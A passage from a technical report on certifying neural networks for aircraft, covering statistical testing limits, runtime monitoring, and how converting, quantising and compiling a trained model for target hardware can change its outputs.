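In the two-year MLEAP project, run by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, Galibert and colleagues looked for better tools to measure completeness (whether the data cover the whole ODD) and representativeness (whether the data have the right proportions). From more than 80 references, they identified over fifteen factors that affect these two properties. They tried the most promising methods on small data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

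No method they tested could isolate even some of the factors. All the results needed expert interpretation, and the experiments on speech data gave nothing useful. They recommend using the ODD to decide in advance what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases. This is sensible, but representativeness remains largely a matter of judgement, and a 99.9% confidence level does not include the risk that the judgement is wrong.

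The applicant can reduce that risk by sampling from real operations. For instance, a company could install the camera on aircraft already in service, without connecting its output to the cockpit, and select recorded images at random. The sample would be representative of those aircraft, routes and seasons, but not necessarily of others.

The MLEAP experiments gave precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. Galibert and colleagues advise applicants to supplement bounds with statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers designed to include the correct one with a chosen frequency. They also note that 95% accuracy means little until someone has examined how the other 5% of cases are distributed.

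### Are they independent?

A detector that misses an aircraft in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so Durand and colleagues keep all the images of a landing in the same data set. Their certification set contains 3,488 real images from nine flights.

That split prevents the training data from leaking into the test, but it does not make the 3,488 images independent of one another. If they were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give the error rate to within 2.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If all the images from a flight gave the same result, the sample would amount to nine observations and the margin would be 45 points. The actual margin lies between these two figures. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent images by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation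 between their scores. With 388 images per flight, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the set to the equivalent of about 88 independent images.

The cautious solution is to treat each flight or encounter as one sample. The team averages the score over each sample and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the averages, which also lie between 0 and 1. Flights can still resemble each other if they share a pilot, an airport or a week of good weather, so the team has to spread them across pilots, airports and weeks.

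The required data then take much longer to collect. Durand and colleagues assign the runway detector a maximum failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Demonstrating this takes 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week, so with one approach per flight it could have recorded that many in about 75 weeks, which is long but possible for a test campaign.

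### Are the labels correct?

The team needs a correct label for every test image. If each image is scored 0 or 1, the measured error can differ from the true error by as much as the share of wrong labels. For example, if 1% of the labels are wrong and the measured error is 2%, the true error could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, before allowing for sampling error.

Label errors are a particular problem in a zero-failure test. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test set of 300,000 images has 300 wrong labels. Somebody will investigate when a wrong label makes a correct output look like a failure, but not when the detector and the labeller make the same mistake, because the test then records a success. A person labelling the images may well miss the same distant aircraft in glare as the network does. If the team corrects only the labels that disagree with the detector, the measured error rate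 will therefore be too low.

Durand and colleagues used outside companies to label their runway images, gave the annotators precise instructions and checked a random sample from each batch. Checking a random sample is better than checking only the apparent failures, but it has the same statistical limit as the test itself, because 300 correct labels in a row show only that fewer than 1% are wrong. For very low failure rates, the team needs an independent source of truth, such as satellite positioning records for both aircraft.

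### Can developers use the test set again?

If a model fails, the worst way to improve it before retesting is to add the test images it got wrong to the training data, because the new model may memorise them and the bound no longer holds.

Cima and colleagues say that developers may evaluate several models on one test set if they control this carefully. Suppose the certification team plans for at most ten attempts and tells the developers only "pass" or "fail". When developers build a new model, they then know nothing about the test images except that the earlier models failed. This leaves only ten possible models in the sequence, so the chance that a bad one passes is at most ten times as large as for a single attempt. To restore 95% confidence, the zero-failure test needs ln(10/0.05)/p, or 5.3/p, images. For a failure rate p of 10⁻⁵, that means 530,000 images instead of 300,000.

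In the procedure that Durand and colleagues propose, a certification team keeps the test data and runs the model on them. After a failure, the team may describe the general characteristics of the failed cases, but it does not release the images for training. A message such as "the model misses runways in low sun" helps developers fix a real weakness. However, the more detailed the feedback, the greater the risk that after several rounds developers will have fixed only the weaknesses that this test set reveals. Using a new test set for the final attempt avoids this problem.

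Even if each test uses new data, the team has to count failed attempts. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing each test, the chance that at least one of twenty such models passes is 64%.

### A proposed statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a general certification procedure based on sampling. First, an authority publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to check whether the system meets the limit. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

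RoMA takes one input, such as an image, and creates many slightly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then tests whether these values follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the normal curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs in one category, averages the results and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average.

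The first stage is useful whatever method follows it, because it prevents a developer from choosing the acceptable failure rate after seeing the results. A public limit also lets an independent laboratory repeat the test. The second stage has serious weaknesses as evidence of generalisation:

- gRoMA starts from images that the network already classifies correctly. If a detector misses every aircraft against a low sun, those images drop out of the calculation. The result measures stability around correct answers and not the error rate in service.
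- The normal curve is least reliable where it matters most. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a value six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies a little over three away. A test that finds the samples consistent with a normal distribution says little about the curve beyond them.
- Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks, in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. That is a good result for ordinary failure rates, but an error of 0.01 is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

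They also state, correctly, that Hoeffding's inequality lets developers calculate the sample size for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. That size is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million samples a second. They give no sample size or measured failure rate for their example, a car's automatic emergency braking system, and they leave a full empirical validation to future work. An authority could adopt the two-stage structure now, but it should not accept a certificate for 10⁻⁹ obtained this way.

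### The limits of testing

The main objection to relying on tests, that they would take too long, predates modern neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

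Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could complete its tests in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, and the traffic detector receives six images a second. Even with faster computers, somebody would still have to collect billions of hours of independent, correctly labelled flight data for the detector.

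Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, arrived at a similar limit with Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. If an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t + t₀)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a billion hours, an observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. Strong evidence from elsewhere could shorten the test, but that evidence would have to provide almost all the support for the claim. Littlewood and Strigini do not regard 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as an absurd requirement, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still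 have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Measurement does not show that conventional avionics software meets this standard. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C, which declines to give guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Certification at the highest levels relies instead on the chain from requirements to code and tests. That chain is weaker for a neural network, so the objection is more serious for neural networks than for the software it was first aimed at.

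For the runway detector, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach takes 75 weeks at 400 approaches a week. Durand and colleagues give 10⁻⁷ per approach as the requirement for a Hazardous failure. Demonstrating that would take about 1,400 years, or 14 years with a hundred times as many flights. In practice, testing alone can therefore support a Major failure condition, but hardly a Hazardous one. EASA's current guidance for neural networks has the same limit, since it excludes levels A and B.

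### Asking less of the network

The aircraft can meet a strict requirement even if the network does not, provided that other equipment catches the network's errors. In Xwing's design, the runway detector is one part of a landing system that also uses satellite navigation and radio beams from the ground, so the detector's own requirement is only 10⁻⁴ per approach.

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the rate of joint failure only if the failures are independent. If the camera system fails once in 10,000 approaches and satellite navigation once in 100,000, independent failures would coincide once in a billion approaches. Butler and Finelli show how hard it is to establish independence by testing. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once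 in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years will most likely show no joint failure.

Experience with conventional software suggests that such joint failures are common. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two networks trained on similar images could both miss an aircraft in front of the sun. A camera and a satellite receiver have less in common, so independent failures are more plausible, but a wrong runway position in a shared database could still cause errors throughout the landing system.

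### Monitoring in flight

Test results apply only while the aircraft operates in the conditions that the test represented. Cima and colleagues consider it essential that the system checks whether its inputs still fit the distribution identified during development. A runtime monitor does this during flight. The monitor in Xwing's landing system also checks the outputs: whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the detected runway is the expected one, whether the runway's corners form a plausible shape, and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped.

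A monitor can alert the crew to a failure they would otherwise not notice. For the traffic detector on a piloted aircraft, this lowers the failure's severity from Hazardous or Major to Minor. An autonomous aircraft has no pilot to take over, so it needs another safe response, such as switching to a different sensor or abandoning the approach.

The applicant also needs evidence that the monitor works. If the network fails once in 10,000 approaches and the monitor catches 99% of the failures, an undetected failure occurs once in a million approaches. But to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, the applicant needs about 300 independent failures, all of them caught. Collecting that many would take about 3 million approaches. Developers can create failures artificially, with simulated fog or a covered lens, but the monitor may be better at catching these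 than failures nobody thought of. Simple geometric checks are easier to justify, because conventional methods can verify their code and engineers can work out which errors they catch.

### Keeping the evidence about learning

Cima and colleagues still recommend examining the training process, although the substitution argument makes it irrelevant to the statistical bound. In their proposed strategy, if quantisation or pruning requires further training, developers do it during the original training phase. They evaluate the trained model and study how learning progressed. They assess the effect of the later conversion, mainly for traceability, and then verify on the target platform anything they have not yet shown with enough assurance. Developers still compare the two models' errors on the same data to check the conversion.

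Durand and colleagues consider traceability essential for the model and the certification data, but treat records of the training data and training run as good internal practice that may matter less for certification. Their position follows from the substitution argument if the test data are representative. MLEAP found no reliable way to measure representativeness, so the more cautious approach of Cima and colleagues is easier to defend.

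Process evidence cannot close the gap to 10⁻⁹ either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, that is 90%. Process evidence is more useful for finding particular errors that a random test would miss. For example, a test set without traffic cones cannot reveal that a network mistakes them for helicopters, but an engineer reviewing the training images may notice that they contain no cones either.

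## What changes when a trained model is converted for its target hardware?

Tests on the deployed model can establish its error rate without any analysis of the conversion. Developers still need to understand the conversion so that they can find the step responsible if the deployed model performs worse than the trained one. An applicant who wants to reuse results from the trained model also needs to know how each step can change the outputs.

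Most conversion steps would leave the function the network computes unchanged if computers calculated with exact real numbers. The table lists the usual steps in order, although some tools combine several.

| Step | What it does | Exact in real arithmetic? | How it can alter outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Fixes the weights and operations, switches off training behaviour | Yes | A layer stays in training mode |
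| Export | Rewrites the graph in an exchange format | Yes | Wrong or ambiguous translation of an operation |
| Operator fusion | Merges neighbouring operations | Yes | Different rounding, faulty merging rules |
| Winograd convolution | Trades multiplications for additions | Yes | Larger rounding errors |
| Quantisation | Stores numbers in fewer bits | No | Rounding and clipping throughout the network |
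| Pruning | Removes weights or groups of weights | Only if they had no effect | A different function |
| Code generation | Writes source code for each operation | Yes, apart from approximated functions | Order of additions, approximations of functions such as the exponential |
| Compilation | Translates source code into machine instructions | Yes | Combined or reordered operations, compiler faults |
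| Execution | Runs the program on the target | Yes | Choice of library routine, number of threads, type of chip |

### Freezing and export

Some layers behave differently in training and in service. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales intermediate values using the mean and spread of the current batch of images during training, and stored averages afterwards. If a developer freezes the network with this layer still in training mode, the traffic detector's output for one tile depends on which other tiles are in the same batch.

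Developers then export the frozen graph to an exchange format, most often ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). The ONNX specification defines a graph model, data types and a set of built-in operators. A converter replaces each of the training framework's operations with one or more ONNX operators. For instance, PyTorch finds the largest value in each row and its position with a single operation, which the converter replaces with two ONNX operators. The converter must also be updated as the ONNX operator set changes. By 2023, the set had gone through 18 versions, with 149 additions and 217 updates.

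*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved fault reports, 100 each for the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters. Replacing operations accounted for 74% of the faults. The converter crashed in 56% of the reports, which at least alerts the developer. In 33%, it produced a valid file that behaved differently from the original network.

Fault reports do not show how often a conversion goes wrong, so Jajal and colleagues also ran tests. After conversion, 20 of 1,605 real models (1%) gave different outputs, compared with 320 of 3,544 artificial models (9%) that a tool had assembled from supported operators. The researchers counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more, which is about one rounding step in 32-bit arithmetic for values near 1, so some of these cases may be harmless. Common network designs seem to convert more reliably than unusual ones,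 so an applicant has a reason to choose one.

### Fusion, Winograd convolution and rounding

Operator fusion saves time because the processor no longer has to store the result of one operation and read it back for the next. Suppose a layer computes z = w·x + b, and batch normalisation then computes γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the stored mean and spread and γ and β are learned constants. A converter can merge the two into a single layer with new constants:

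w′ = γw/σ and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β

The merged layer computes w′·x + b′, which is the same function. But the computer has to round w′ and b′, so the results can differ in the last digits.

The merging rules can also be wrong. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes a fault in which PyTorch's compiler changed the output by merging a padding operation with two operations that rearrange data. PyTorch's developers gave the fault their highest priority, and it has an entry in the public CVE list of security vulnerabilities.

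Winograd convolution reduces the number of multiplications. Convolution slides a small filter along the image and, at each position, adds the products of filter weights and pixels. With a three-weight filter g₀, g₁, g₂ and four pixels d₀ to d₃, two neighbouring outputs normally take six multiplications:

y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ and y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

The Winograd method computes four products instead. The sums of filter weights do not depend on the image, so the computer calculates them once in advance.

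- m₁ = (d₀ − d₂)g₀
- m₂ = (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
- m₃ = (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2
- m₄ = (d₁ − d₃)g₂

The outputs are y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄. In y₀, the term d₂g₀ appears with a minus sign in m₁ and a plus sign in m₂ + m₃. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, but rounding can leave a small remainder.

As in training, the order of additions also matters. A three-term example from Szasz (2025) shows how the spacing between representable numbers causes this. A 64-bit floating-point number keeps 53 significant binary digits, so between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even whole numbers. The number 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it down to 2⁵³:

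(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2

The second answer is correct, and the first leaves out both of the added ones. The same error occurs at 2²⁴, or about 17 million, in the 32-bit format that most networks use.

Errors of this size rarely change a decision. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four widely used tools, then compared every decision with the original model's on 7,854 test photographs or 1,938 test sentences. No decisions changed in 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision. But NVIDIA's converter, TensorRT, allows the lower-precision TF32 format by default, and that setting changed nine decisions for one of the classifiers.

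### Quantisation and pruning

Quantisation usually replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory. Suppose the weights in a layer lie between −1 and 1 and its input values, called activations, lie between 0 and 6. Weights stored as integers from −127 to 127 then have a step size of 1/127, or about 0.0079, and activations stored as integers from 0 to 255 have a step size of 6/255, or about 0.0235. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 2.5.

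| | Exact value | 8-bit code | Value after quantisation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 38 | 0.2992 | −0.0008 |
| Activation | 2.5 | 106 | 2.4941 | −0.0059 |
| Product | 0.75 | 38 × 106 = 4,028 | 0.7463 | −0.0037 |

The product is about 0.5% too small. A neuron adds many such products, and their errors partly cancel. The processor normally keeps the running total in a 32-bit integer, so these additions are exact. It then multiplies the total by a scale factor and rounds the result to an 8-bit code for the next layer, a step called requantisation.

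Developers calibrate the range of the activations by running a few hundred images through the network and recording the values. If the largest activation in calibration was 6 and an image in flight produces 8, the deployed model clips that value to 6. A single extreme calibration image widens the range, which makes every quantization step coarser.

Rane's results show why average accuracy is a poor check on conversion. An 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-50, made with Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, was only 0.15 percentage points less accurate than the original, but it gave a different answer for 4.07% of the images, or about 320. It corrected 102 of the original's errors, introduced 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 100 or so cases. Across all the image classifiers, four 8-bit conversions kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original's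 but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions.

The choice of calibration images had almost as large an effect. Rane built the 8-bit ResNet-50 twice with the same tool, using a different set of 256 calibration images each time, and the two versions disagreed on 3.4% of the test images. The calibration set is therefore part of the deployed model's configuration, and developers need to record it and keep it under the same control as the weights.

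Most of the changed decisions were ones the original network had made by a small margin. In one small classifier, 84% of them fell among the tenth of images for which the original network's top two scores were closest. For a traffic detector, the small-margin cases are likely to be distant or partly hidden aircraft, so the changes may be concentrated in conditions that matter for safety.

Rane uses the same pattern to find faulty conversions. Before conversion, the developer selects the 200 training images with the smallest margins. Any changed decision on these images triggers a warning. This check caught all 40 image conversions that altered at least 0.5% of decisions, while 200 random images caught 95% of them. The check raised no false alarms on exact conversions. It needs little enough computation to run after every build, but it does not show whether the changes it detects are acceptable.

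Conversion to 8 bits affects some networks much more. The compact classifier EfficientNet lost at least 9 percentage points of accuracy with every tool Rane tried, and with TensorRT 98% of its decisions changed. The loss can also vary with object size. When Shin (2026) quantised the object detector DETR in *Is INT8 Portable?*, its average precision fell from 0.42 to 0.24 overall, but by 77% to 85% for small objects, which include distant aircraft.

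An applicant can use more than 8 bits. Valot and colleagues tried several number formats on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, using 4,288 samples. The largest deviation from the trained model was 0.0000007 with 32-bit floating point, 0.0004 with 16-bit integers, 0.003 with 16-bit floating point and 0.03 with 10-bit integers. The 16-bit integers deviated less than the 16-bit floating-point numbers because they have no exponent, which leaves more bits for significant digits.

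Pruning often removes the smallest weights. Removing a weight of 0.01 that multiplies an activation of 6 changes the sum by 0.06, about 16 times the error in the quantisation example. Further training lets the other weights compensate. The result is a new network that needs its own evaluation, unless the removed weights were zero or never affected the output. Removing individual weights saves time only if the target can skip the resulting zeros, whereas removing whole channels makes the calculation smaller on any hardware.

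### Code generation and compilation

A file that lists a model's operators and weights does not specify the order in which a processor should add a thousand products. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in a model description. The first contains only the mathematics, and the second adds the number formats and what happens when a value is too large for them. The third fixes the order of every elementary operation and the approximation used for functions such as the exponential. The fourth assigns operations to the processor's hardware, and engineers can reproduce every bit only at this level. ONNX covers the first level with some gaps and only part of the second, so the code generator and the compiler determine the rest.

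Even an ordinary C compiler can alter results at the fourth level. It may combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds only once. Some processors also hold intermediate values in registers at higher precision than in memory. If the compiler runs out of registers and moves such a value to memory, the processor rounds it.

Deep-learning compilers are a larger concern because they rewrite the whole network for speed. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 116 confirmed faults that produced wrong outputs without a crash or warning. Errors in optimising individual operators caused 38% of them, and errors in memory handling caused 34%. Five leading automated test tools together detected only about a third of the faults in a benchmark.

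Optimisations are the main source of faults in other compilers too. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 56 new faults in the compiler TVM and in ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42 of them, and 33 of those were in optimisations. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 25 faults in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, 10 of which silently produced wrong results.

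In one case, the program applies softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, then sums the probabilities and rounds the sum down to a whole number. PyTorch's compiler replaced the sum with exactly 1. The replacement is mathematically correct, but in floating-point arithmetic the sum may come to 0.9999999, in which case the original program outputs 0 and the compiled one outputs 1.

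These test tools search for unusual programs, so their fault counts do not measure the risk for a particular detector. The counts do show that new faults keep turning up in mature, widely used compilers. Comparing the compiled program with the original on random inputs misses some of these faults. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) found faults in 600 of 6,988 AI-written GPU programs that had passed such comparisons. The paper's tool checks a single output position for all possible inputs, which exposes errors that depend on rare combinations of values.

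### One network on different devices

A finished model file can give different results on two machines. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran fixed networks on 75 platforms. On CPUs, the main cause of deviations was instructions that process several numbers at once, which change the order of additions. On GPUs, the main cause was the software's choice of convolution algorithm at runtime. In one example, two Intel processors labelled an image "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, and an AMD processor labelled it "coat" with 0.49999996.

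Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, generated 100,000 artificial networks from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on five makes of accelerator. They counted two outputs as equal if they differed by less than about 0.0005. The rate of agreement with an NVIDIA chip was 99.8% for AMD, 99.6% for Intel, 95% for Huawei and 86% for Apple. The causes of disagreement included instruction order, faulty operators and different treatment of exceptional values such as infinity. The networks and their inputs were random, so a well-known detector's outputs would probably match across chips more often.

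For 8-bit models, two recent studies seem to contradict each other. Shin ran the same quantised ResNet-50 file on several processors and a GPU, using 1,000 images. Pairs of devices that used the same integer routine gave the same decision on every image, while pairs that used different routines gave the same decision on only 958 to 965, although accuracy was almost the same. With the full-precision model, decisions matched on every pair of devices tested.

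In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) found the opposite pattern on small ARM computers. Changing the software routine on a single chip altered the full-precision outputs for every image, though no predicted label changed. The 8-bit outputs were identical byte for byte, including those of two larger networks on chips that used different integer instructions.

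Requantisation, the step that scales and rounds each integer total, probably explains the difference. Integer sums are exact, so two routines disagree only if they requantise differently or if an intermediate value overflows. The routines that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared evidently round the same way, while several of Shin's did not. Overflow is a particular risk on some older Intel-compatible processors, where one instruction adds two products in a 16-bit total. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, but the processor caps the total at 32,767 without warning. An applicant therefore cannot infer repeatable results from the number format or the make of chip, and has to know which routine runs on the target.

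An aircraft with redundant computers may use two different chips so that one design fault cannot disable both, and may compare their outputs to detect a failure. If the chips round 8-bit totals differently, a strict comparison could report a failure on about 4% of images even when both work correctly.

The software may also silently ignore the developers' instructions. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular set of fast routines, ONNX Runtime accepted the request but used the standard ones. Shin sent a quantised ResNet-50 to a Qualcomm accelerator, which discarded the supplied scale factors without an error message, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. An accelerator from the Korean company DEEPX rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer. Both chips worked properly when their vendors' software did the quantisation, but then the applicant depends on a conversion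 that the vendor controls.

### What each kind of hardware lets an applicant inspect and predict

The hardware determines how many of these effects an applicant can rule out by analysis and how many they can only measure. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with logic circuits that engineers configure after it is manufactured.

| Hardware | What the applicant can inspect | What the applicant can predict | Main drawback |
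|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | Source code and machine instructions | Results, and worst-case time on a single core | Slow for large networks |
| GPU | Its own code, but little of the vendor's libraries and drivers | Typical speed, but hardly the worst case | Secret internal design |
| FPGA | The complete logic design | Number formats, order of operations, clock cycles | The logic needs its own design and verification |
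| Custom chip, own design | The complete logic design | The same as for an FPGA | High cost, and no changes after manufacture |
| Custom chip, bought from a vendor | Usually only what the vendor discloses | Mostly what tests reveal | The vendor's software may control the conversion |

The FPGA is the most promising choice for a large network because it calculates in parallel and the authority can examine its design. Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, engineers at Airbus, argue for it in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) and describe an FPGA design as a white box. For a small network, an ordinary processor is simpler.

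A converted model's speed is hard to predict from the hardware's data sheet. In Shin's tests, 8-bit arithmetic made ResNet-50 up to 2.1 times faster on processors with a special instruction for integer products, but about 1.7 times slower on processors without one. On the DEEPX accelerator, a detector that needed less calculation than ResNet-50 processed only 41 images a second, compared with ResNet-50's 1,079, because its much larger output had to pass through a narrow connection to the main processor. Object detectors often have large outputs, so an applicant has to include data transfer in the timing analysis.

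### Code generators for certification

An applicant can generate plain C code from the model description, rather than trust a deep-learning compiler, and treat that code like other airborne software. ACETONE, which researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA helped to develop, produces such code for single-core processors. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues extend it to multi-core processors in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026). They treat the network as a set of interdependent tasks and compute a fixed schedule for the cores in advance. They then check the result through worst-case execution time analysis and measurements.

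Valot and colleagues used ACETONE and a similar tool, onnx2c, to put a small network that estimates loads on a helicopter onto an embedded processor. With the C compiler's optimisations switched off, neither version deviated from the trained model by more than 0.0000007 over 2,000 samples. This approach produces slower code and limits the choice of operators. Neither tool supported the recurrent layers in another network, a helicopter weight estimator, so the engineers modelled that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. They also always had to adjust the exported ONNX file before a code generator could process it, and each adjustment is another transformation to check.

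### A safety-related version of ONNX

A code generator can only be as precise as its input. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) proposed extending NNEF, another exchange format, to record how a network's calculations are distributed over several processors. Engineers can then trace each change made for speed and show that it preserves the model's meaning. The paper also mentions a new working group on an ONNX profile for aeronautics.

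That effort has become SONNX, short for Safe ONNX, which aims to remove the ambiguities without departing from the standard. Jenn presented the working group's method and first results in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk. In *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public collection of code from the project, each finished operator has a description in words, formulas and examples, with explicit restrictions on its inputs. A formal specification in Why3, a program-verification tool, defines the operator's mathematical meaning. A more concrete version works on data structures that C can use, and automatic provers check that it satisfies the specification. Why3 then extracts C code from the concrete version.

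This would let developers check each translated operator against a precise definition, which addresses the stage where Jajal and colleagues found most converter faults. But the collection covers only some operators, and its one complete network is a logistic regression, a very simple model. The build process compiles the extracted C code only to check its syntax, so an applicant would still have to verify the compiled program. A proof about real numbers also wouldn't cover rounding on the target, which would need a separate analysis.

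### Arithmetic with repeatable results

Developers can make floating-point sums repeatable by fixing their order, as the RepOps library does for training. They can also use an accumulator wide enough to hold the whole sum without rounding, so the order doesn't matter. Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects for rounding error, makes sums more accurate but does not guarantee the same result in every order.

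Fixed-point arithmetic is often the better choice on an FPGA. It stores each number as an integer with a set number of binary digits after the point, so additions are exact unless the total overflows. Geyer and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, requiring every decision to match the 32-bit original. With 13 fractional bits, the fixed-point version met this requirement on their test images, whereas an 8-bit quantised version matched on 85.8% of them. They estimate that a large FPGA could process 1,106 images a second in fixed point, compared with 243 in floating point with ordinary sums and about 150 with exact sums.

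For ResNet-18, the calculated upper limit on the fixed-point error across all possible inputs grew with each layer until it was too large to be useful. The perfect match has therefore been shown only for the images tested.

Another proposed remedy for 8-bit models restricts the scale factors to powers of two, so that requantisation becomes a shift of binary digits. Shin reports that this gave identical results for two routines on one GPU, but reduced agreement between an Intel processor and an ARM processor from 958 images in 1,000 to 919 or 869, depending on how Shin rounded the factors. The coarser scale factors increased the rounding differences, and the existing software did not treat powers of two as exact shifts. Restricting the scale factors is therefore not enough unless the applicant can also control the routine that processes them.

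## How do results carry over between the trained and the deployed model?

Some conversions for deployment change a network's outputs by less than a millionth, while others change 4% of its decisions. Whether a result for one model also holds for the other depends on how much their outputs can differ and on the margin by which the result holds. For example, if a detector must find 95% of aircraft and the trained model finds 97%, the deployed model can lose up to two percentage points and still meet the requirement.

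Cima and colleagues rank the possible relationships between the trained model f̂ and the deployed model T f̂ by strength. In the table, m measures the distance between two outputs, and ε and ε′ are small positive numbers.

| Relationship | Condition | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | T f̂(x) = f̂(x) for every input x | Every property of the outputs |
| Close everywhere | m(f̂(x), T f̂(x)) < ε for every input x | Properties that hold with enough margin, including robustness |
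| Close on average | The outputs are identical with probability above 1 − ε′, or their average distance is below ε | Averages such as the error rate, but nothing about a particular input |

Execution time does not carry over under any of these conditions, because it is not a property of the outputs. Cima and colleagues warn that quantisation may rule out identical outputs. After a complete change of hardware and software, an applicant may struggle to establish even the weaker conditions. Cima and colleagues therefore also allow a more direct condition, under which the applicant shows only that if the trained model has a certain property, the deployed model has it too.

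### A budget for the conversion

Valot and colleagues turn that direct condition into a procedure. By their definition, a conversion preserves the semantics if the deployed model implements the ML model description and still meets every performance limit that the trained model met. An applicant could show this by repeating all the tests on the target. Alternatively, engineers could reconstruct the training framework's arithmetic and reproduce it exactly, but that is very costly and works for only one version of the framework. The proposed method avoids both:

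1. The designers set a limit R for each metric M, such as a mean absolute error of at most 0.07.
2. The implementation engineers work out how much M could worsen if every output moved by up to ε. This amount is the budget g.
3. The designers check that the trained model meets the stricter limit R − g, or R + g if a higher value of M is better.
4. The engineers check that the deployed model's outputs stay within ε of the trained model's.

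For the mean absolute error, the budget follows from the triangle inequality. If f(x) is the correct answer, then for every sample

|T f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |T f̂(x) − f̂(x)| + |f̂(x) − f(x)|

The conversion can therefore raise the average by at most ε, so g = ε. If the trained model's mean absolute error is 0.053 and the limit is 0.07, ε can be as large as 0.017.

Only step 3 needs labelled inputs. A separate team that knows neither the metrics nor the labels can carry out step 4, and it can use as many unlabelled inputs as it likes.

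The size of ε depends on how closely the engineers replicate the trained model. Valot and colleagues number their four levels of model description SL0 to SL3, and each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What the two models share | Remaining sources of deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations | Number formats, order of operations, approximated functions, hardware |
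| SL1 | Number formats and overflow behaviour | Order of operations, approximated functions, hardware |
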